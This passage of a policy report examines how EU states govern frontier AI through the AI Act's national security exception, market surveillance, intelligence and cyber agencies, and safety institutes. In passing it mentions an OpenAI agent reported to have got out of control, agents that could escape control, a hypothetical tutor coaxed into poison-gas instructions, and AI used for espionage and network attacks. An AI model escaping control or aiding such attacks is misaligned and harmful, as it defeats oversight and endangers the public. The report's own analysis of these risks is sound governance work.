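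| Article 2(3) AI Act | Use AI systems for defence and national security without following the Act | Policing and civilian uses; it confers no power over developers |
| Article 346(1)(a) TFEU | Withhold information to protect essential security interests | Companies cannot use it to refuse the Commission's requests |
| Article 346(1)(b) TFEU | Depart from EU rules, such as those on tenders, for arms and war material | Ordinary commercial products, including most AI software |

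### Three examples

An intelligence service might license a commercial language model, fine-tune it on intercepted messages and use it to look for signs of planned sabotage. The AI Act does not cover this system, or the work of any contractor that helps to run it for that purpose alone. The service probably does not take on a model developer's duties either, because those apply to companies that place models on the market, and the service supplies its version to nobody. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it sells. It may also refuse to sell to the service or forbid certain uses in its contract, and Article 2(3) does not override that. The rules on interception still apply, so if telecoms operators supplied the messages under a legal order, the order must satisfy the test in *Privacy International*.

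*The service lends the tool to the border police*, who want it to flag travellers who may pose a security risk. The Act then applies, even if the loan lasts only a month, because checking travellers at a border is not exclusively a national security purpose. The Act's bans are already in force, including the ban on using profiling alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Assessing the security risk an individual traveller poses is a high-risk use, and the full requirements for such uses apply from 2 December 2027.

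The border police would then need technical documentation for a system that they did not build. By giving the tool a new, high-risk purpose, they would probably become its legal provider, with all the duties of one. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider owes a new one documentation, a list of known failures and access for testing, among other things. An intelligence service could argue, with good reason, that the Act cannot make it reveal how its tools work. The police might therefore be unable to show that the tool complies. Commissioning a separate version from the start, on data that the police may lawfully hold, would be safer.

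The AI Act does not prevent a state agency from running a classified evaluation of a frontier model, for example to find out whether the model could help someone attack a water system. Before release, the Act excludes testing, except in real-world conditions such as on a working water plant. After release, the duties of a model provider fall on the company, not on a state body that only examines the model. If the agency builds an attack system around the model and uses it only for national security, Article 2(3) excludes that system as well.

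The agency has no right of access, so if the developer declines to share an unreleased model, the agency must wait and test the public version. If it then finds a serious danger, it can warn the Commission, and Article 346 lets it keep the details of its methods secret. But the Commission must give reasons when it restricts a model, and the developer can challenge the decision in court. The Commission would struggle to act on a finding that the state will not disclose at all, so the agency should plan from the outset which results it could declassify.

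### The case against the exception

Civil society groups object that the exception removes safeguards where AI can do people the most harm. An intelligence service can use AI to decide whom to watch, and the person affected may never learn of it. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology criticised the clause, and Vogiatzoglou reports that they fear governments will stretch it to cover areas such as border control. Member states share no definition of national security that would prevent this. Governments have stretched the idea before, when several invoked national security to deflect questions about Pegasus, a commercial spyware program that can take over a phone. *Automating Authority*, by Statewatch, a group that monitors European policing, also criticises the secrecy that the Act permits for police and border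 agencies, and describes how governments, with France in a leading role, worked to weaken the safeguards.

Governments defend the exception with the reasons in recital 24 of the AI Act. They argue that the treaty leaves national security to the member states, that this work has its own operational needs, and that national rules already govern it. For military uses, they consider international law the more suitable framework. They also worry that documentation and registration would reveal a security service's capabilities to adversaries.

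The need for secrecy does not justify excluding these uses completely. The Act lets police forces register high-risk systems in a section of the EU database that the public cannot see, and legislators could have given intelligence services something similar. A stronger argument for the exclusion is that the EU has no general power to regulate how a state runs its intelligence services. That argument is weaker for private contractors, which EU law regularly regulates, so the critics' case is most persuasive there.

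The exception may have little commercial effect. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many suppliers will find it profitable to build a version for national security alone, since a product also sold to the police must comply with the Act anyway. For frontier AI, the more serious gap concerns systems that the security services build or adapt themselves. An agent that an intelligence service runs on its own networks could malfunction or escape control just as a company's agent could, but the Act would not require human oversight, logs or incident reports. National parliaments can close this gap without EU action by writing equivalent requirements into the laws that govern their services and having a body with security clearance carry out inspections.

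## Enforcing the EU AI Act from a national capital

Outside national security, a government's strongest legal powers over AI products come from the AI Act. These powers cover systems that companies build on frontier models, but not the models themselves. For the models, the national market surveillance authority has to turn to the European Commission.

### Inspecting, correcting and banning a system

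Most of these powers come from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, which Article 74 of the AI Act extends to AI systems. An authority may demand technical documents, inspect a company's premises without warning and buy products under a false identity to test them. For high-risk systems, Article 74 adds full access to the documentation and to the training and testing data. The authority may see the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and its other tests have proved insufficient.

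Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate a system when it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it, which also stops existing customers from using it. The company has at most 15 working days to comply and must make the correction everywhere in the EU where it has sold the system, so one country's order can protect people in all 27. If the company does not comply, the authority may restrict or ban the system, but only in its own country.

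A company may claim that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a sensitive field such as recruitment, for example because it only does a minor preparatory task. Article 80 lets the authority check that claim and fine the company if it made the claim to escape the rules. If a high-risk system meets every requirement but is still dangerous, Article 82 lets the authority order the company to remove the danger. The Commission then reviews the order.

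A national authority that bans an AI system must notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object, or 30 days if the system falls under one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other states must restrict the system too. If somebody does, the Commission hears the authority and the company, then decides within six months of the notification (60 days for a prohibited system) whether to extend the ban to every member state or require the first state to lift it. Even a small country can therefore start an EU-wide ban, although it may have to defend its evidence against a larger country where the company is based.

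### What an authority can enforce in December 2026

These powers are of little use unless a system has broken a rule, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed most of the relevant rules. The duties for high-risk AI in fields such as education, recruitment, credit and border control now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under the European Parliament and Council's final text, high-risk systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

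Recital 157 of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), reserves the risk procedure for high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and dangerous systems that break the transparency rules. Until the high-risk duties apply, authorities can in practice use the procedure only against the other two groups. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibitions have also covered AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The transparency rules require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and providers to mark AI-generated content.

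A chatbot that helps people write malicious software could comply with all of this, as long as it does not pretend to be human. The Act addresses that danger mainly through duties on model developers, which national authorities cannot enforce.

### The chatbots that moved to Brussels

The Act's original Article 75 let the AI Office supervise systems that a company had built on its own model, but it did not clearly exclude national authorities. The Omnibus gave the Office sole charge of most such systems, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. According to Uuk, the Commission has since designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so the Office is now solely responsible for ChatGPT on both grounds. It is also solely responsible for Anthropic's Claude app, because Anthropic built the app on its own model.

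National authorities keep a supporting role for these products. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before banning a system from that country's market. When a provider reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system, the Office passes the information to the authority of the state where the provider or its legal representative is based. The Office may also ask an authority to inspect on its behalf, and may borrow the authority's experts if the authority agrees. Any fines go into the EU budget.

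A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, but only through its country's single point of contact, which deals with Brussels on the Act. The request must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions the company allegedly broke. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and either announce that it will use its powers or explain why not. If it declines, the national authority cannot take over the case.

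The shift makes sense for products such as ChatGPT, which depend so heavily on the model underneath that one team should examine both. It also helps people in countries that still have no working authority. But it leaves no fallback if the AI Office is slow or overloaded. The Omnibus promises the Office adequate resources, but this is subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed. Letting national authorities impose temporary restrictions while the Office decides would have been a sensible safeguard.

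### Indirect routes to the model

The closest thing national authorities have to direct power over a model developer is the right to request its technical documentation. According to the European Commission, providers of general-purpose models must give this documentation, which covers how they trained and tested the model, among other things, to the AI Office and to national authorities on request. If a developer refuses, only the Commission can punish it. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

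Article 75(3) gives national authorities firmer support. If an authority has made every reasonable effort to get information about the model inside a high-risk system and still lacks it, the AI Office must answer its request. This route will be of little use until the high-risk duties apply.

Under Article 88(2), an authority's request for the Commission to use its powers over a model must be "necessary and proportionate" to the authority's tasks under the Act (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). A general worry about a new model is therefore not enough. A request is much more likely to meet this test if it rests on a concrete case, such as a product whose dangerous behaviour the authority has traced to the model. Even then, Article 88 does not oblige the Commission to act.

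Another problem is that few national authorities employ people who can test a frontier model, though they can call on the scientific panel under Articles 68 and 69. The panel has up to 60 members, with one to three nationals from each member state, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of national preparations. Evidence that convinces the panel's experts could also lead to a qualified alert, which might succeed where an ordinary request has failed.

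The AI Board gives governments influence over the rules rather than over individual models. It has a standing subgroup in which market surveillance authorities can compare cases, and the Commission will find a pattern across several countries harder to ignore than one complaint. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take utmost account of the Board's opinion when it assesses whether codes of practice cover the duties of model developers. Many large developers use the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act. A government that finds the code too weak on, say, loss of control could seek a critical opinion from the Board, but it would have to persuade the other states' representatives, and the Commission would still decide.

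### Most states missed the deadline

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, 13 of the 27 had not announced any authorities a little over a week before the deadline, and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. On the deadline, none of the five most populous states had both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority formally in place.

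| State | Late July 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Unofficial draft from before the 2025 election | Law in force on 29 July 2026 |
| France | No announcement | Bill pending, with the consumer protection directorate as coordinator |
| Italy | Bill in parliament | Law in force since October 2025; the cybersecurity agency supervises the market |
| Spain | Supervisory agency set up in 2023, but implementing law still a draft | Law still a draft |
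| Poland | Draft law | Bill through the lower house on 11 June 2026, awaiting the upper house |
| Netherlands | No announcement | Draft law from April 2026 giving the task to ten sector authorities |

Some smaller states did better. Denmark's law took effect on the deadline. Euronews (2025) reported in September that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had named about 15 authorities and described itself as one of the few states that were fully ready. Ireland relies on existing regulators and plans a new national AI office to coordinate them.

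Progress after that was slow. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight single points of contact on the Commission's list in March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page marked three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision. The list probably understated progress a little, since it omitted Denmark. The most recent full count, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, is dated 17 June 2026. It found that 9 states had designated both kinds of authority, 12 had done so partly or had only made proposals, and 6 had named none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Germany's law, almost a year late, then brought the number of complete designations to at least ten.

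*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays to disputes between ministries and regulators over who should get the job (as reportedly happened in France), slow parliaments (as in Luxembourg), and politics (as in Germany, which held an early election in 2025).

The delays in effect helped to justify giving companies more time. A recital of the Omnibus lists the late creation of national structures among the reasons why compliance had become more burdensome than expected and the Act needed amending. The delays also affect national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. All 27 states have named these bodies, but since the Omnibus the bodies obtain companies' documentation through the market surveillance authority, which several states have not yet set up.

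The Commission can take a state that names no authority to the Court of Justice, but such cases move slowly. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that the Commission sent formal letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for not properly designating authorities under the EU's deforestation law, nearly three years after the deadline. At that pace, a government that ignored the AI Act's deadline would receive its first letter in 2028.

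### Germany's implementing act

The Bundestag was due to vote on Germany's law, the KI-MIG, on 11 June 2026, according to the industry association Bitkom (*Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt*, 2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, let it pass in July after an attempt to send it to mediation failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026).

Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, is the market surveillance authority wherever the law does not name another. The agency calls this arrangement a hybrid (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Regulators that already supervise a product, such as a medical device, also supervise the AI in it, and the financial regulator BaFin covers AI in banking and insurance. The Bundesrat wanted the agency to supervise AI in regulated products as well (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des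 Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). That would have concentrated scarce AI expertise in one place. The government's approach lets companies keep the regulator they know, and the agency runs a competence centre that helps the other regulators with difficult decisions.

The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) also shows some of the choices that the Act leaves to a government:

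- An independent three-member chamber within the agency supervises high-risk AI used by police, border authorities and courts. It reports to the Bundestag every year.
- If the agency wants to act against a federal tax authority, it needs the finance ministry's agreement. Without agreement by the deadline the agency sets, the case passes to the ministry.
- Authorities cannot fine public bodies.
- A company that fails to hand over required documents or logs faces a fine of up to €50,000 under the German rules. The Act's own, much larger fines apply to more serious breaches.

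The second rule fits poorly with the Act's requirement that authorities be independent, because a ministry would judge its own tax offices. The €50,000 fine would not deter a frontier developer. Both matter less for frontier AI than the law's scope, which is limited to AI systems. The law gives the Federal Network Agency no power over models, and could not have done so.

### A dangerous chatbot, step by step

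Suppose a firm in Berlin sells schools a chemistry tutor built on an American company's frontier model. The tutor marks pupils' answers and adjusts their lessons accordingly. In December 2026 a teacher complains to the Federal Network Agency that a pupil can, with a little persistence, get the tutor to explain how to make a poison gas.

The agency first finds out who made the system. Because the Berlin firm and the American developer are separate companies, the agency keeps the case. If the developer itself sold the tutor, the agency would have to pass the case to the AI Office and could wait up to four months to learn whether the Office would act.

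Next, the agency tests the tutor. KI-MIG lets it test remotely, through the software interface, and bring in outside specialists. If the tests confirm the complaint, the agency needs a rule that the firm has broken, and in December 2026 it may not find one. A tutor that marks pupils' work is high-risk, but the duties for such systems don't apply for another year. The tutor does nothing that the Act prohibits, and it tells pupils that it is an AI. The agency can still warn schools, press the firm to fix the problem, and alert the authorities responsible for general product safety, though lawyers disagree about how far product safety rules cover software.

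Other national regulators can sometimes move faster. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. But the authority can use that power only against breaches of data protection law, and an AI tutor could give dangerous chemistry lessons without breaching that law.

If the firm launched the tutor after 2 December 2027, the agency would have a much stronger case, because the Act will then require the firm to assess foreseeable misuse and reduce the risk. The agency can give it up to 15 working days to do so. The firm might add a filter or switch to a safer model. It could also challenge the order in court, which under German administrative law normally suspends the order unless the agency declares it immediately enforceable.

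The firm may reply that the fault lies in the model and that the developer will not share its test results. The agency can then ask the AI Office for the information, and its investigation may stall for up to 30 days. If the firm still does not fix the tutor, the agency can ban it in Germany. The agency notifies the other states through the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, as KI-MIG prescribes. If another state objects, the Commission takes over the decision and may overrule the ban.

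Even a successful ban removes only the tutor from the market. The same model may power hundreds of other products, and a pupil could perhaps get the same answer from the developer's own chatbot. The agency can send its test results to the Commission and ask it to examine the model. After that, the agency has no control over the case, and Article 88 does not entitle it to learn the outcome.

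## Putting intelligence and cybersecurity agencies to work on AI risk

Unlike a regulator acting against an AI product, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies do not need a broken rule before they can act. They can track a hacking group that uses an AI model, warn a company that a foreign state wants to steal its model, or help a hospital under cyberattack, regardless of who made the model involved or whether its developer complies with the AI Act. These tasks mostly fall within their existing mandates, so a government can direct the agencies to work on frontier AI by changing priorities and budgets, without waiting for a new law.

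### Why the EU depends on national services

The EU has no intelligence service that can intercept messages or recruit informants. Its Intelligence and Situation Centre, INTCEN, belongs to the EU's diplomatic service and writes analyses for EU leaders. It works from public information, diplomats' reports and whatever assessments national services choose to send. Those services hold back their most sensitive material because every extra reader makes a leak more likely. Article 73 TFEU leaves states free to organise cooperation on national security among themselves. Their domestic security services do so through the Counter Terrorism Group, which sits outside the EU's institutions and also includes the British, Norwegian and Swiss services.

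In a 2024 report for the European Commission, former Finnish president Sauli Niinistö recommended a full EU service for intelligence cooperation. In November 2025 the Commission said it was considering a small intelligence cell in its secretariat. Neither plan would let the EU run its own spies. The AI Office, which supervises frontier models, therefore has no way to find out for itself whether a foreign state has stolen one, and the AI Act does not require national intelligence services to tell it.

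Cooperation on cybersecurity is closer, partly because a technical warning, such as the address of a malicious server, reveals less about its source. The NIS2 Directive links national incident-response teams in a network, CERT-EU protects the EU's own institutions, and ENISA analyses threats for the whole EU. In November 2026 ENISA warned that AI was industrialising cyberattacks and shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). A state in trouble can also call on a reserve of private incident-response companies that ENISA manages, but national teams still answer calls for help from victims such as hospitals.

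### Who does the work in France, Germany and the Netherlands

| Country | Coordination | Intelligence | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | SGDSN, the secretariat for defence and national security under the prime minister | DGSE abroad, DGSI at home | ANSSI, part of the SGDSN |
| Germany | National Security Council, with the chancellor in the chair | BND abroad, BfV at home | BSI, under the interior ministry |
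| Netherlands | NCTV, the coordinator for counterterrorism and security | AIVD (civilian), MIVD (military) | NCSC, under the justice ministry |

The foreign intelligence services are much larger than the cybersecurity agencies. The DGSE has about 7,000 staff. The BND has about 6,500 and a planned 2026 budget of roughly €1.5 billion. BSI has about 1,800 posts, and ANSSI has a little over 600 people. The AIVD, which works at home and abroad, has more than 2,000. None of these agencies appears to publish how many of its staff work on AI.

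The coordinators matter because findings about AI concern several ministries. Germany's National Security Council, which replaced two older cabinet committees, first met in November 2025. If the BND learned that a hostile state had obtained a frontier model, the Council could bring the interior, defence and economy ministers together to decide how to respond. BSI and ANSSI also share their technical knowledge with their countries' AI safety institutes.

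### Finding out who is misusing models

To establish that an attacker used AI, an agency combines intercepted communications, software recovered from victims and information from partners. Some malware makes this easier. *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026*, from the Dutch coordinator NCTV (2026), describes malware that contacts an AI model during an attack to get new commands or rewrite its own code. Investigators who find such a program may be able to see which model it contacted and what it requested.

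This annual assessment, published in November, is the first in its series to show that attackers use AI. They mostly use it in a supporting role, for example to find unknown flaws or write malware faster.

Developers often know more than the state does about how their models are misused. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out most of the work in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had records of the activity because the attackers used its service. A European agency generally gets such records only if the company shares them or a court in the company's home country orders disclosure. When attackers run an openly available model on their own computers, no developer has records to share.

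Assessments also go out of date quickly. In April 2024 BSI judged that no AI could attack arbitrary networks by itself, and that none was likely to in the near future. By November 2026 Microsoft had found state-linked groups and criminals using Artex, a tool in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a network and attack its passwords. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) reported that in some cases they gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting a victim. Annual threat reports are too slow to keep up, so agencies probably need to publish shorter updates as well.

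Agencies can also assess what new capabilities make possible before anyone misuses them. ANSSI has published an opinion on what AI's recent advances in mathematics mean for cryptography, which relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve.

### Warning developers and data centres about theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can usually remove its safeguards. The research institute RAND concluded in 2024 that companies could not yet protect weights against a top-priority operation by the most capable states, and would need help from national security agencies to do so. This matters in Europe because Mistral, the best-known European developer, trains its models there, and American companies run theirs in European data centres.

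A warning usually begins with something an agency cannot publish, such as an intercepted message. The agency works out what it can say without exposing the source, then privately briefs the company on what to search for, such as file names, network addresses or the attackers' usual way in. If the company finds traces of the attackers, the agency learns more about them and can warn others.

The Netherlands has shown how intelligence agencies can investigate and publicise espionage outside the AI sector. In 2023 the MIVD and AIVD found Chinese espionage software on a small defence research network. They published the technical details in February 2024, and by June the Dutch authorities had established that the same campaign had compromised at least 20,000 firewalls worldwide. Few public warnings in Europe specifically concern model weights, but in 2023 the AIVD published a guide to developing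 AI systems securely that covers attempts to reverse-engineer a model. France's DGSI regularly publishes anonymised cases of economic espionage so that other companies can learn from them.

### Vetting staff

Insiders may be able to steal information that hackers cannot reach. In 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced a Russian engineer who had worked for the Dutch chip companies ASML and NXP to three years in prison for passing on chip technology. In 2024 Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, warned companies about North Koreans who used false identities to get remote IT jobs.

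Besides issuing warnings, governments can screen private employees, but only where the law allows it. In the Netherlands, a minister can designate posts from which someone could seriously harm national security, and a joint AIVD and MIVD unit screens the people who fill them, normally within eight weeks. In France, the SGDSN steers a scheme that lets laboratories and companies create restricted zones, which nobody may enter, in person or over the network, without the responsible ministry's approval. A government could use either scheme for the few people who can copy a frontier model's weights.

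Extending vetting to a developer's whole staff would be a mistake. AI companies recruit worldwide, and an intelligence service can learn little about a candidate who has spent most of their life in a country that does not cooperate with it. Long waits would drive researchers elsewhere. A check at hiring also gives little warning of pressure that a foreign state may later put on employees or their families.

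### Alerting and helping operators

Under NIS2, an operator in a listed sector must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The national response team should, where possible, reply to the early warning within a day. It can help contain the attack, scan public-facing systems elsewhere for the same weakness and alert other operators. CERT-FR, ANSSI's response team, publishes alerts listing the affected systems and what administrators can do until there is a fix.

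NIS2 does not require victims to report whether the attacker used AI. An agency could start asking victims this and tell them to preserve any instructions to an AI model that they find in the attackers' files. This information would improve the agency's own assessments and give the Commission concrete evidence it otherwise lacks about a model.

### How the agencies responded in 2026

On 3 August Germany's BfV and BSI warned about the growing danger from powerful models after an OpenAI agent got out of control, but also saw opportunities in the technology (ntv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026)). On 24 September seven Dutch bodies, including the intelligence services, the police and the prosecutors, jointly called on senior leaders to make cybersecurity a priority (AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026)). They asked these leaders to get basic security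 right, check whether their protection was still adequate and take signs of AI-related danger seriously.

According to NCSC-NL's *AI is accelerating and amplifying threats*, attackers do not need frontier models for this because easily available models are already good enough. Much of the danger would therefore remain even if frontier developers were perfectly supervised, which is a good reason to spend money on defence. The Dutch statement was not binding and set no targets, so nobody can say what it achieved. The Dutch law that implements NIS2, in force since 15 August, will probably do more because it is binding.

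The hardest test came in October, after researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. PHP's developers kept them secret for two months while they prepared a fix, according to InternetUA's *У Франції превентивно відключили державні сайти* (2026). On the evening of 20 October they announced that the flaws existed and promised the fix for the following afternoon. For most of a day, attackers and defenders both knew about the flaws, but no site could install the fix.

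CERT-EU told organisations to take their sites offline if they could not patch in time. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans PHP* (2026), an alert dated 21 October, advised administrators to isolate systems running versions that no longer receive updates. It also offered two temporary workarounds, but noted that CERT-FR had not validated them and that one helped against only one of the flaws. ANSSI also asked the French interior ministry to take its vulnerable sites down. The websites of the tax service and almost all prefectures, which represent the state locally, went offline. InternetUA reported that ANSSI had counted more than 600,000 servers using PHP in France.

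Other governments did much the same, according to *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany's federal IT provider shut down several websites. Finland's state IT centre closed the government's public web services, and a Danish company owned by municipalities took down the platform that schools use to contact parents. In the Netherlands the NCSC took its own website offline, and the port of Rotterdam, the government portal and many hospitals followed. The NCSC's decision was understandable, but a cybersecurity agency ought to have a second website, built on different software, so that people can still get its advice in an emergency.

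The German, Belgian and Finnish authorities said that day that they had seen no successful attacks. A week later, Claessens (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that attackers had run commands on several vulnerable servers. According to SC Media UK (October 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*), the successful attacks known by 26 October were on a researcher's decoy servers. The shutdowns probably prevented some break-ins by removing targets during the most dangerous hours, but nobody can show how many. On 30 October ANSSI warned that the problem was not over, because routers, firewalls and connected devices also contain PHP, often without their owners' knowledge (Jonniaux, 2026, *Failles PHP*).

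In November BSI raised its rating of Germany's IT security from "tense" to "tense to critical", citing AI and attacks on software flaws (BSI's *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026)). Its data ended on 30 June, so the rating does not reflect the autumn. Attackers now exploit a new flaw after eight days on average, the news agency dpa reported in *Alltagsgeräte im Visier*, its article on the assessment. An organisation that installs updates once a month will often install them after attacks have begun.

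NCTV reports that Dutch organisations still patch flaws too late, even when the NCSC has warned them that attackers are using those flaws. It blames a lack of leadership, money and staff, and notes that small companies have fewer legal duties and get less help from the state. Britain's own National Cyber Security Centre said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop (November 2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

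Attackers may also have used Artex against the Commission, in a cyberattack confirmed on 19 November, according to Le Monde Informatique. The Commission collects developers' confidential documents about their models, so governments with strong cybersecurity agencies have their own interest in helping to protect it.

### Where this can go wrong

Secrecy can keep a finding from the officials who could act on it. Intelligence services follow a rule called originator control, under which a service may not pass on information from a partner without the partner's consent. Suppose an American service told the BND that a model had helped someone plan an attack on a water system. Without that service's consent, the BND could not inform the Federal Network Agency or the AI Office, and the model might stay on sale unchanged. Governments can reduce the problem by planning early what they could declassify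 and by giving a few people in each regulator security clearance.

The same rule weakens parliamentary oversight. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the government could refuse to give a parliamentary inquiry a list of search terms that the American NSA had supplied to the BND. French law bars the eight members of parliament who oversee the intelligence services from examining current operations or exchanges with foreign services. Under such limits, a parliament may never learn that ministers ignored an intelligence service's warning about an AI danger. Governments reply, with some justification, that foreign partners would stop sharing information if more people saw it. The Dutch have found a reasonable compromise. Since 2024 a specialised review committee, the CTIVD, has been able to make binding decisions about some of the services' cyber operations.

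Europe's services also rely heavily on American intelligence, and the leading AI developers are American. An American agency has little reason to tell a European government about the failings of an American company. NCTV admits that the Netherlands detects and counters only a limited share of Chinese cyber operations against it, so losing American help would weaken its defences. Washington is also willing to cut off access to the models themselves, as it did in June 2026 when it temporarily barred Anthropic from offering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign companies and individuals. The heads of the AIVD and MIVD said in October 2025 that they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States and were working more closely with other European services. Closer European cooperation will help, but it cannot quickly replace the NSA's reach.

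Some agencies both advise companies and regulate them. Since December 2025, BSI has supervised about 29,500 organisations under Germany's NIS2 law and can fine those that neglect their duties, but it is also the agency that victims are supposed to call. A company that fears a fine may call late or leave out embarrassing details, even though NIS2 says that reporting an incident must not in itself increase a company's liability. Combining the roles needs fewer scarce experts, and a supervisor who has seen real attacks will ask better questions. The Netherlands separates the roles, with the NCSC helping victims and sector regulators inspecting and punishing companies.

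BSI also has a trust problem because it answers to the interior ministry, which is responsible for the federal police and the BfV as well. Police and intelligence services sometimes want to keep a software flaw open to use it themselves. In 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org published documents showing that BSI had helped develop the software German police use to secretly search suspects' computers, while publicly denying any involvement. A researcher whose AI tool has found a serious flaw needs to be sure that BSI will get it fixed.

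## Setting up a national AI safety institute

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises the government. It tries to find out what a model can do before somebody misuses it, whereas intelligence and cybersecurity agencies mostly learn this afterwards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the EU and ten countries, including France, Germany and Italy, endorsed a statement supporting such institutes. As of December 2026, France and Germany appear to be the only EU member states that have founded one.

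The AI Office already evaluates frontier models for the whole EU, so the case for a national institute is not obvious. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market, not by how exposed any one country is. The AI Office therefore has no particular reason to ask how a new model could affect German banks or power stations. A government without its own testers also depends on what foreign institutes choose to tell it. Both arguments are stronger for a large state than for a small one, which might have to put most of its specialists into a single institute.

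### The British, French and German institutes

Britain founded its institute in 2023 and has run it since as a unit of its science and technology ministry. Bitkom's position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* describes it as a kind of technology start-up inside the government. Within eleven weeks it had recruited researchers from leading universities and AI companies, with personal help from the then prime minister. It now employs more than 250 people, has priority access to the state's computing capacity and publishes at the leading AI conferences. It cannot give companies orders, but in Bitkom's view developers let it test unreleased models because its staff are skilled enough to give them useful findings.

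France took a different route. Clara Chappaz, then the minister for AI, announced the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, or INESIA, on 31 January 2025, according to Indiplomacy. This was days before France hosted an international AI summit. INESIA has no legal personality of its own. Its purpose, as Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) put it, was to bring together national bodies that already existed:

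- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency.
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science.
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory. LNE (2025) counts more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in language processing, image processing and robotics.
- PEReN, a team of state data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms.

The SGDSN, the prime minister's security secretariat, steers the group together with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise, the DGE.

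ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* describes the work of INESIA's members. They measure how far AI models and agents can contribute to a cyberattack, what sensitive biology and chemistry knowledge models will share, and how models respond to competing narratives in public debate. The results inform the state's security advice, including on deploying AI agents, and help it detect foreign information manipulation. They also support the application of the AI Act.

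In December 2026 ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. Its starting point is that advanced models can analyse source code and carry out complex technical tasks, which could also help defenders find weaknesses quickly. In 2027 INESIA plans to improve evaluation methods, develop French expertise in attacking models to test them, follow up on the diagnosis of incidents and work more closely with other countries' institutes. The government does not appear to publish how many people work for INESIA or what it costs, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this work the four bodies would have done anyway.

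Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit, to found the country's institute, DE-AISI. The decision followed a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's model Claude Mythos against the German financial system (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). The institute's tasks will include examining laws for emergencies, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

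DE-AISI opened in Berlin on 31 August, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). For now it is a "nucleus" of staff from two existing agencies. BSI handles security, and the Federal Network Agency handles safety more broadly. The nucleus was already at work in early August. The government has promised a second phase with more subjects and more capacity, but the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported on 27 October that the government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding.

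| | United Kingdom | France (INESIA) | Germany (DE-AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2023 | 31 January 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
| Host | Science and technology ministry | SGDSN and DGE | Digital ministry and interior ministry |
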